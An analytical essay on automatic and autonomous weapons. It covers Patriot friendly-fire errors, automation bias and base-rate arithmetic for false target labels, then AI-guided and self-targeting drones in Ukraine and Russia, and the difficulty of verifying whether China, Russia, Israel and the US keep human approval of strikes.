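The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the board counted as threatening defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

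The same batteries operated among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a death. It found that the main IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units did not share enough information. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks better than the few missiles that Iraq launched.

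The board told the Pentagon to fix the IFF system, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and give operators more control over major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It wanted more human control because it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft to engage at the same time. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off.

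Commanders and advisers who had just seen automatic engagement in a real war asked for more constraint. This is strong evidence against the claim that combat experience pushes militaries towards removing constraints, at least where many friendly aircraft are flying. Automatic mode may still have been the right choice against the ballistic missiles, because some of the nine might have got through if crews had used semi-automatic mode.

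### Over-trust and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's work on the problem, concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. It had also treated supervision as an easier version of manual control rather than a different job.

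Psychologists call part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Staying vigilant is a separate difficulty, because even a person who trusts the machine no more than it deserves may miss a bad track after hours in which nothing has happened.

Crews over-trusted Patriot in 2003 partly because its fatal errors were rare. About 60 units served for 30 days, or 1,800 unit-days, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is one such error per 900 unit-days. There were probably other false labels that did not lead to a shot, but most crews could serve a whole war without seeing a fatal one, and they would learn from experience that the system was right. Exercises can correct this by showing crews far more false alarms than they would meet in the field.

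Hawley wrote in 2017 that he had become less optimistic about such systems. He thought the technology might be easier to improve than the people and organisations around it. Better software could reduce the number of false labels, but crews who saw fewer of them would find each one harder to doubt.

### When people made the fatal decision

Supporters of automation can reply that people do worse. Their best example is what happened aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes on July 3, 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military jets also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

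Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US Navy, found that the data recorded by Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members had reported it descending towards the ship. Rogers had a little under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's team attributed much of the error to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting what they saw to the attack they expected. The attack on the Stark the year before had given the crew reason to expect one.

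The Flight 655 error was nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the machine's data was right and the crew misreported it. It shows that an approval step can fail even when the officer has minutes to decide. Whether automatic fire would have done better depends on the rule in force. A system set to fire only at sea-skimming missiles would not have fired on an airliner climbing above 10,000 feet. But a system set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and did not answer radio warnings might have fired on Flight 655, which met that description.

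Crews have made similar mistakes more recently. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. Automatic firing would not remove any of these problems, because an automatic mode also needs working equipment and correct identification.

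The 2026 war with Iran has produced at least one confirmed case of friendly fire between allies. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait on March 2, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not say whether the fire came from the ground or the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If they are right, automatic ground-based fire did not cause the losses. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses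 without giving a cause.

The case therefore counts as fratricide but is not evidence for or against automatic modes. A US F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4 should not yet be counted as fratricide. Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that Iran blames another American F-16, but that CENTCOM was still investigating the cause.

### Two friends among eleven hostile labels

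A system can identify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong about many of the tracks it labels hostile. Suppose a battery's radar follows 20,000 friendly tracks during a campaign and mislabels one in 10,000 of them as hostile. Suppose also that the enemy fires nine missiles and the system detects every one. These numbers are hypothetical, though close to the scale of 2003.

The system produces two false labels (20,000 ÷ 10,000) and nine true ones. Two of its eleven hostile labels, or 18%, are friends. A salesman could truthfully advertise the system as 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft, but the officer who sees the word "hostile" faces nearly a one-in-five chance that it is wrong. In general,

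share of hostile labels that are friends = F × e ÷ (F × e + M × d)

where F is the number of friendly tracks, e the rate of false labels, M the number of real missiles and d the share of them that the system detects.

The result depends heavily on how many friends and enemies are in the air. The table is for the same software, with an error rate of one in 10,000, and assumes that it detects every missile.

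| Situation | Friendly tracks | Real missiles | Expected false labels | Share of hostile labels that are friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 20,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Campaign like 2003 | 20,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Heavy raid, with friendly aircraft kept away | 500 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

A commander can therefore make automatic mode far safer without changing the software, by switching it on only during raids and keeping friendly aircraft out of the sector while it is on. Leaving it on for days without a raid is dangerous.

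The share also differs between types of target. In 2003 Patriot mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and engaged nine real ones. It mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and the unclassified accounts from the Defense Science Board and the Ministry of Defence mention no engagement of a real one. On this public record, one in ten of the supposed ballistic missiles was a friendly aircraft, as was the only supposed anti-radiation missile. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the Army had a much better case for automatic fire at ballistic missiles than for quick fire at anti-radiation missiles.

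The calculation treats false labels as independent. Real errors tend to cluster, because one fault can affect many tracks. If a whole squadron flies with the wrong IFF codes, the false-label rate that night may be a hundred times the average.

### When automatic fire is worth its errors

Whether to use automatic fire depends on how many more missiles get through when a person has to approve the shots, and on how many friendly aircraft that person saves, so an error rate of 18% alone does not rule it out.

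Let M be the number of real missiles and W the number of false hostile labels. Let x be the share of missiles that get through only because approval takes too long, and c the share of false labels that the person catches. Approval then lets M × x extra missiles through and saves W × c aircraft. If a missile hit costs L and a lost aircraft costs A, automatic fire does less harm when

M × x × L > W × c × A

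For simplicity, this example assumes that every interceptor hits its target. With nine missiles and two aircraft mislabelled as missiles, a person who must approve each shot and catches half of the false labels saves one aircraft. If a missile hit and a lost aircraft are equally bad, automatic fire is better once approval lets through more than one missile in nine, or 11%. If a missile hit would be five times as bad, because it would strike a crowded barracks, the threshold falls to about 2%.

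In the ship example from the previous section, approval came in time against the slower missile, so x is close to zero and the approval step should stay. Approval came too late against the faster missile, so x is 1, and automatic fire is better unless a missile hit would do less than a ninth of the harm of losing an aircraft. That can happen when the missile is heading for empty ground, in which case the crew can let it fall.

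The value of c deserves as much attention as the delay. Where review is nominal, c is close to zero and approval only adds delay, but a military can raise c. In the Tornado case, raising it would have meant loading the second IFF code and getting the battery's communications equipment to Kuwait on time.

Reducing W may keep losses lower still. Safe corridors that halve the number of false labels would save the same one aircraft as a person who catches half of them, without letting any extra missiles through. Narrower criteria also reduce W, but criteria that are too narrow will miss unfamiliar types of missile. Both measures help in any mode, so a proposal to remove the approval step should show its effect with them already in place.

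### How far the precedent extends

Autonomous weapons have been at sea since 1980, by the capability test that diplomats discussed in September 2026. That precedent is a weak argument for letting attack drones choose their own targets, because most of what makes Phalanx acceptable is missing from an attack on people.

A missile flying low and fast towards a ship can be identified as a threat by its movement. It carries no one and cannot surrender. The ship's gun fires only at what comes close and only while the danger lasts, and the sailors who switch it on are among those most likely to suffer if it fails. A fighter on land, by contrast, often moves like anyone else. It can be unlawful for a soldier to shoot him if he is wounded or surrendering, and a radar track doesn't show either condition.

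The arithmetic is also worse on land. Suppose a drone searches a district with 50,000 civilians and 100 fighters. Its software finds 80 of the fighters and mislabels one civilian in 1,000 as a fighter. The drone would then target 80 fighters and 50 civilians, so 38% of the people it would attack are civilians. To lower that share to the 18% in the Patriot example, the software could mislabel no more than about one civilian in 2,800. Civilians do not carry transponders, and a commander cannot clear them from a city for the length of a raid, as he can clear aircraft from a corridor.

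Attack drones fall in between as targets. They carry no people, but on radar they can resemble birds, light aircraft or the defender's own drones. A base in open desert that grounds its own drones during a raid has a good case for automatic fire, because its conditions are close to those of a ship at sea. The case is weaker for a base beside a civil airport, where the sky is crowded, as it was when Patriot failed.

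## Telling lost radio links apart from lack of speed: drones in Ukraine

Air-defence crews switch to automatic fire when they have too few seconds to approve a shot. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually has time to choose a target, but often loses the radio link before the drone reaches it. Both problems push armed forces towards autonomy, but software that takes over when the link is lost can still be limited to attacking the target a person has chosen.

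The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a quadcopter carrying explosives. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers it by hand into the target. If a jammer blocks the video or the pilot's commands, the drone will probably miss.

### Why so many drones miss

Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Her interviewees blamed misses on jamming, terrain, signal delays and the difficulty of manually flying a drone at a moving target.

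Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 m, and use larger transmitters to disrupt much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who led Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces when the study appeared, said that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

A drone can also lose its link without jamming when it dives below the radio horizon. By the horizon formula used earlier for ships, a pilot 40 km away with an antenna 4 m high loses contact over flat ground once the drone is below about 60 m. A hill or a row of buildings cuts the link sooner.

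The signal delay is two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 m in that time, while the pilot's reaction time of perhaps a quarter of a second adds only about 4 m. Speed matters here, but removing an approval step would not help, because the pilot has already chosen the truck and is struggling to steer using delayed video.

### From remote control to self-selection

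Developers have moved control from the pilot to the drone in stages. Each stage reduces how long the drone needs its radio link, but only the last takes the choice of target away from people.

| Stage | Who picks the target | How long the drone needs its link |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The pilot | Until impact |
| Lock-on | The pilot | Until the pilot marks the target |
| Onboard recognition in a set area | The pilot, from objects that the software marks | Until the pilot confirms one |
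| Self-selection | The software, within limits that people set before launch | Until launch |

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how lock-on works. The pilot finds a moving truck in the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck and the software takes over. One algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone. The module that provides this terminal guidance costs about $50 to $100. On a rival system, VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link still works.

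Lock-on defeats a portable jammer because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range. In combat, Ukrainian recognition software locks on from about 1 km on average. A drone flying at 25 m/s then crosses the last 300 m in 12 seconds without needing a signal. If the jamming is between the pilot and the target area, VGI-9 can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side, where the pilot takes over again.

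At the recognition stage, software searches the video for types of object it has learned. A kit from ZIR System recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. Software that can mark a minivan for a pilot could also attack it without the pilot, so the last two stages may differ by little more than a confirmation step. According to CSIS, ZIR's developers aim for their system to find and attack targets by itself.

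### What lock-on adds to hit rates

CSIS reports that terminal guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The table converts success rates like these into numbers of drones, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Its first two rows use the rates front-line operators gave for flying by hand.

| | Reported success rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
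|---|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions | 10–15% | 7 to 10 | 15 to 22 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3 | 4 to 7 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2 |

These rates come from interviews, and CSIS did not measure them itself. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies sell guidance systems. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed. CSIS puts the gain at three to four times, which fits only the top of the unguided range, since going from 10% to 70% would be a sevenfold gain. For a highly skilled pilot, the gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. An improvement is believable because lock-on removes several known causes of failure, but the exact figures are not reliable enough for budgeting.

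Ukraine's armed forces ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that they wanted about a million drones, half of those they bought in 2025, to have AI guidance.

These guided strikes all kept the constraint that a person chooses the target. The gain came from automating the steering in the last seconds, so the 70–80% figure does not support letting weapons select their own targets.

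By the same figures, self-selection could raise the hit rate much less than lock-on did. If lock-on raised hits from 20 in 100 to 75, it nearly quadrupled them, while turning all 25 remaining misses into hits would add only another third. Self-selection would also fix only the misses that happen because the link fails before the pilot can mark a target. But success rates leave out missions that nobody flies because the area is too heavily jammed or too far away, and self-selection might make some of those possible.

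To measure its effect, an army would have to fly both kinds of drone against similar targets under similar jamming, and count hits on the wrong targets as well as the right ones. No such comparison is public.

### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

Russia appears to have gone beyond lock-on when it struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, which relays the *New York Times* investigation, reports that earlier AI-guided drones needed a pilot to confirm the target and used AI only for the last few hundred metres, to resist jamming. Ukrainian investigators say the drones Russia tested over the city between May and July left the decision to strike to an onboard computer.

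According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces, and they carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage. The module was unencrypted, so they could view its code and stored images of the terrain. They said the code listed the types of object the drone had learned to attack.

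The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have steered it, but a drone flying a preset route to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The terrain images show how it navigated. The computer shows little by itself, because Ukraine's German-made Vector reconnaissance drones carry the same model and their manufacturer insists on keeping operators in charge. Bondar called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. The list of target types is stronger evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need one.

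It is less clear what investigators recovered from the drone that killed the three civilians. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the *Times* article. Antena 3 reports that investigators found a Jetson in that drone too, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions such computers only in the wreckage of others. All the technical findings come from Ukraine or from experts working with its officials, and no outside laboratory has published an analysis of the code. We think Russia was probably testing autonomous target selection over Zaporizhzhia, but we are somewhat less certain that the fatal drone picked its own target.

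The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The deaths therefore do not show that the software mistook people for a target, and humans had also chosen the petrol station. The strike is evidence that Russia has tried self-selection in an attack on a city and that its drones can make navigation errors near homes, but it gives no error rate for recognising targets.

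Jamming did not force Russia to leave the final choice to software either. Because a propane tank doesn't move, a planner with a recent photograph could have marked it before launch, and the drone could have used its stored images to find it without a radio link. Software that recognises tanks would save the planner some work and might correct small navigation errors, but defenders can exploit it. Zaporizhzhia has put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

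### A test, a trial and an advertisement

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a more extreme case in June 2026, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. About two years earlier, he said, a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then entered "Terminator mode", in which software searched a set area for targets and attacked whatever it recognised. The operators had no video and could not call the drones back. Piloted drones later found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

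The evidence for this is thin. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that no recording shows the attacks and that Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test himself. Whoever inspected the site inferred that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers, but artillery and piloted drones were also operating in the area. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence that weapons of this kind have killed soldiers. He also has an interest in the matter, since Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now need a person at the last step.

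Even if the account is accurate, it gives little reason to let drones select their own targets. If each success destroyed a different target, three of the ten drones hit something, a rate no better than a skilled pilot's when flying by hand and well below the rate with lock-on. Ten drones are too few to prove much, and the area may have held few targets. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots.

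Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method widely because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He also said that officials and companies were discussing whether to loosen the rule, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose regiment took no part in the test, said in 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that his pilots' drones lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the last metres, but that an operator always takes part in the decision. An officer has reason to describe his unit's conduct favourably, but his account matches what CSIS heard from manufacturers.

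Ukraine has since run other trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said the country had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. The ministry's ban therefore seems to have exceptions for tests, or to apply less strictly than its wording suggests.

Claims about Ukraine's Hornet drones deserve less confidence. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, says that Hornets "reportedly" struck supply routes around Mariupol in June and locked on to targets without human intervention. It does not explain who chose the targets. The description also fits ordinary terminal guidance, in which a pilot picks a target and the drone then locks on and needs no further intervention. The Hornet should not count as a fielded weapon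 that selects its own targets until someone publishes a step-by-step account of what the pilot and the drone each control.

Russia's V2U loitering munition, which also carries a Jetson computer, has been in combat since February 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports months of self-targeting trials with it. Around the time of her 2025 study, Bondar said that Ukraine's battlefield did not yet have "killer robots", according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. In a later study, she claims that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. Claims about drone autonomy in this war can become outdated within a year.

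### Autonomy as a matter of survival

CSIS describes replacing soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces, and Ukrainian military and industry officials repeatedly told its researchers that they shared this goal. Russia has far more people to send to the front than Ukraine does. Terminal guidance also shortens training, since a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Outsiders who ask Ukraine to give up such weapons are asking it to accept more dead soldiers and perhaps the loss of the country. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He also dismissed the human in the loop as an illusion, because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine.

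Most of this supports moving soldiers out of the line of fire, which can be done while they still make the decisions. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely.

The shortage of pilots is a better argument for self-selection, since a pilot can fly only one drone at a time. But an autopilot can do most of the flying. If a flight takes ten minutes and choosing the target takes 30 seconds, a pilot who only chooses targets could in theory serve 20 drones, provided that they arrive one after another with working links. Self-selection would save the remaining 30 seconds per drone.

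Critics reply that software may fail to tell civilians from fighters. A camera can recognise a van, but whether the van is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what. A drone without a link cannot receive a correction, so a mistake about the search area could lead it to attack Ukrainian troops. InternetUA raises both the risk to civilians and the risk of friendly fire. Both sides also use inflatable tanks and other decoys, which can fool people as well as software.

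These objections matter more in some places than in others. On a stretch of the front line with no civilians or Ukrainian troops, misidentifying a truck mostly wastes a drone, although surrendering and wounded soldiers are still there. In a city like Zaporizhzhia, nearly everyone on camera is a civilian. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, also raises a military objection. According to Glavcom, he thinks human control remains more effective at this stage of the war.

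### Keeping the link, or doing without it

A pilot can avoid radio by using a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass cable behind it to carry video and commands. Jammers cannot block the signal, and the drone sends out no radio waves for the enemy to detect. Both armies fly such drones. The pilot sees the target until impact and can break off the attack at the last moment, unlike a pilot who has lost the radio link after lock-on.

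The cable adds weight and limits range. If a drone can carry 3 kg and a 10 km spool weighs 1.2 kg, the spool takes up 40% of the load. A 20 km spool would take up 80%, leaving little for explosives. The cable can also snag on a tree or snap, and the enemy may be able to follow it back to the pilot. A 10 km cable is too short to cross the front, where The Straits Times describes a 40 km gap between the two sides.

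Better radios give more range. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones whose fixed frequencies Russian jammers easily disrupted, then developed a model that resists jamming. Shield AI, another American firm, demonstrated that its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft could fly against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukraine ordered more than 200 when the company could build only 120 a year, so the V-BAT cannot quickly solve the problem for an army that built about two million drones in 2024. A relay drone flying high above the front can extend the link past hills, but pilots cannot always get one. Ukrainian units could also lose fewer drones to their own side's jamming by coordinating it, which requires no new equipment on the drones.

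For a fixed target such as a fuel depot, a person can choose the exact aim point before launch, as planners have long done for cruise missiles. For a moving target near the front, lock-on or control by cable is often enough. The case for letting a drone choose its own target is strongest when the target is mobile, beyond the reach of any cable, and in an area so heavily jammed that no pilot could see it long enough to mark it. An air-defence launcher 60 km behind the front that moves every few hours might be such a target.

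A commander who wants self-selection for that mission does not need a general "Terminator mode", because engineered limits could confine the drone to that type of launcher, in an area that recent reconnaissance shows to be free of civilians. To justify even this limited use, the commander would need flight logs showing how often pilots lost the link before they could mark a target, and how many of those flights a better radio or a relay would have saved.

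## Checking whether rival militaries have given up human control

Russia and Ukraine have apparently both tried drones that choose their own targets. But a trial by one unit doesn't show that a military has given up human control, and most claims about rivals rest on much weaker evidence than wreckage. The phrase "giving up human control" is also too broad to check. A navy may let a ship's gun fire by itself at incoming missiles, for example, while an officer still approves every strike ashore. A useful claim names the weapon, the kind of target and the decision that people no longer make.

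### Grading the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and articles | What leaders want others to believe, and what officers are debating | What any weapon does |
| Doctrine | What planners expect and prepare for | Whether units follow it |
| Procurement | What a military is paying for | Whether the product works, and how crews set it |
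| Exercises and parades | That the equipment exists and runs under arranged conditions | How much the organisers staged |
| Recovered hardware | What one weapon was able to do | Which setting it was in, and how many others are like it |
| Observed use | What a weapon did in combat | Often, whether a person or software chose the target |

The order mostly reflects how hard each kind of evidence is to fake. Even observed use can be ambiguous, because a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot locked on to the truck or software picked it out. Evidence of hardware and evidence of use are strongest when combined, as when investigators find a drone without an antenna at the place it struck.

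Evidence should raise an analyst's estimate that a rival has given up human control only to the extent that it is more likely if the rival has done so than if it has not. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival has dropped the human approval step for a certain drone at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The rival then opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. If 90% of states that had dropped the step would oppose the treaty, but so would 70% of states that had kept it, the odds rise by a factor of 9/7 and the chance rises to 24%. Suppose instead that the analyst recovers a drone with no antenna and a list of target types in its memory. If such a find is ten times as likely when the rival has dropped the step, the chance rises from 20% to 71%. These figures are invented, but the difference in strength between the two kinds of evidence is realistic.

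Several reports of the same claim count as only one piece of evidence if they share a source. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine both report that China and Iran expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but both took this from one article in *The Guardian*. The Russian magazine Expert describes the same problem in targeting systems, where several AI recommendations based on one wrong record seem to confirm each other.

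### Why software settings are hard to verify

Satellite images can reveal missile silos but not software settings. A Patriot battery has the same radar, launchers and missiles in automatic mode as in semi-automatic mode. Its crew can switch modes in moments, so an inspector who saw that launches required human approval one day would know little about whether they still did the next.

The timing of shots gives some clues about human control. If a battery repeatedly fires a fraction of a second after its radar locks on, nobody approved those shots one by one, although a commander may have authorised that class of target hours earlier. A longer delay doesn't prove that a person approved the shot, since software can wait too. Captured manuals, intercepted orders and interviews with prisoners can reveal more, because an army has to teach its crews which mode to use and when.

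### China

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for wars in which AI shapes how forces sense, decide and fight. China's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as on the horizon. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected combat to eventually become too fast for human minds. This resembles the hyperwar that Allen and Husain predicted in the same year. An article by a Chinese officer, like one by a retired American general, does not establish what his country's weapons do.

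The Communist Party has its own reason to keep people in control. The PLA is the Party's army, and political commissars share authority with commanders throughout its units. A weapon that acts unpredictably weakens the Party's control over the use of force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general under Xi Jinping, and the PLA's newspaper accused him of undermining Xi's authority over the military. Leaders this concerned about obedience are unlikely to let junior officers choose to hand decisions to machines.

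But a leader who distrusts his generals may prefer software that carries out a central plan to a commander who might hesitate or refuse. The Party's demand for control is therefore good evidence against autonomy that the leadership cannot direct, but weak evidence against autonomous systems that follow the leadership's orders.

Chinese specialists also doubt that the technology is ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. In them, specialists worry about scarce military data, inadequate testing, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and systems whose decisions commanders could not understand or trust. These articles also don't establish policy, and some specialists may exaggerate problems to win research money. Still, the articles are a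 reason not to treat the more excited Chinese forecasts as settled policy.

There is stronger evidence that China is buying AI and autonomous machines for its military. Cole McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou analysed 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices published in 2023 and 2024 in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing. But parades don't show whether a person must approve an attack, and contract notices rarely do.

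China has probably owned autonomous weapons for about three decades, because Israel sold it the Harpy in the 1990s. The Harpy is a loitering munition that flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on their source without a human approving the strike. The claim that China "fields autonomous weapons" is therefore true, but it is not evidence of a recent change or that China has automated attacks on people.

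Official promises suggest that militaries are keeping human control, but they are too vague to be strong evidence. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification and did not cover conventional weapons, where most of the pressure for speed lies.

Presidents Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is a much weaker promise, because a president could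 keep it by ordering an invasion in which every drone selects its own targets.

The Chinese account is even more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This does not give an American planner reason to assume that Beijing has accepted a rule on human approval of shots.

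China is acquiring the means to carry out attacks without human approval, but there is no public evidence that it has removed its approval steps. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. The strongest evidence would come from examining wreckage and observing combat, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. There would therefore be little wreckage to examine and almost no combat to observe whether or not China had kept those steps.

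### Russia

There is more evidence about Russia because it is at war. The drones Ukrainian investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia are the best public evidence that Russia has tried weapons that select their own targets. They do not show how many such drones Russia has or whether its general staff has approved their wider use.

Other Russian equipment fits a slower move towards autonomy. According to Expert, the state arms group Rostec announced in November 2025 that it was mass-producing the GOEN-60, an observation system for attack drones that identifies targets with a neural network. Mass production is stronger evidence of such a move than a prototype would be, but the system may only mark targets for a pilot. Russia also flies many drones connected to their pilots by fibre-optic cable, and an army that no longer wanted pilots to choose targets would have little reason to carry the cable's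 weight.

Russian specialists, like Western ones, disagree about where this leads. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank on arms control, predicted that the human would at some stage slow decisions down, and that removing him would then be most effective. The magazine Expert presents this as a danger, because checking facts takes more time and the military wants AI in order to save time. It also reports that operators who handle more drones have to leave more decisions to the software on board. Kozyulin's prediction is a warning about an incentive, but it could be misquoted as proof that Moscow has decided to remove people.

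At the UN, Russia has accepted that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. A state could choose anything from a pilot's command to preset limits on where and for how long the weapon operates.

In the early 1980s, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system to launch nuclear missiles if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders rejected it and built Perimeter, which left the last decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. They kept this human approval step even though they feared a surprise attack that might destroy the whole chain of command within minutes, about as strong a reason for automation as any military has had. Their choice does not predict what Russia will do with a cheap drone, because a drone's mistake would do Russia's leaders far less harm.

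### Israel

Israel's stated policy still requires human approval of targets. Officers who criticised the reviews of targets identified by Lavender, an AI targeting system, said the reviews involved little scrutiny, but did not claim that Israel had abolished human approval. The military denies that the reviews were cursory.

An inspector with access to the software could find a setting that removes human approval. But when people approve strikes with little scrutiny, the approval button and the written rule stay in place, so Israel's formal policy is weak evidence of how much human judgement its forces apply. Israel has also built the Harpy, which attacks without approval, but it targets transmitting radars, which are much easier to define than militants.

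### How the United States looks from outside

A Chinese analyst who judged the United States by its announcements could easily conclude that it had given up human control. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the United States had last created a command in 2019, for space. Hegseth explained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

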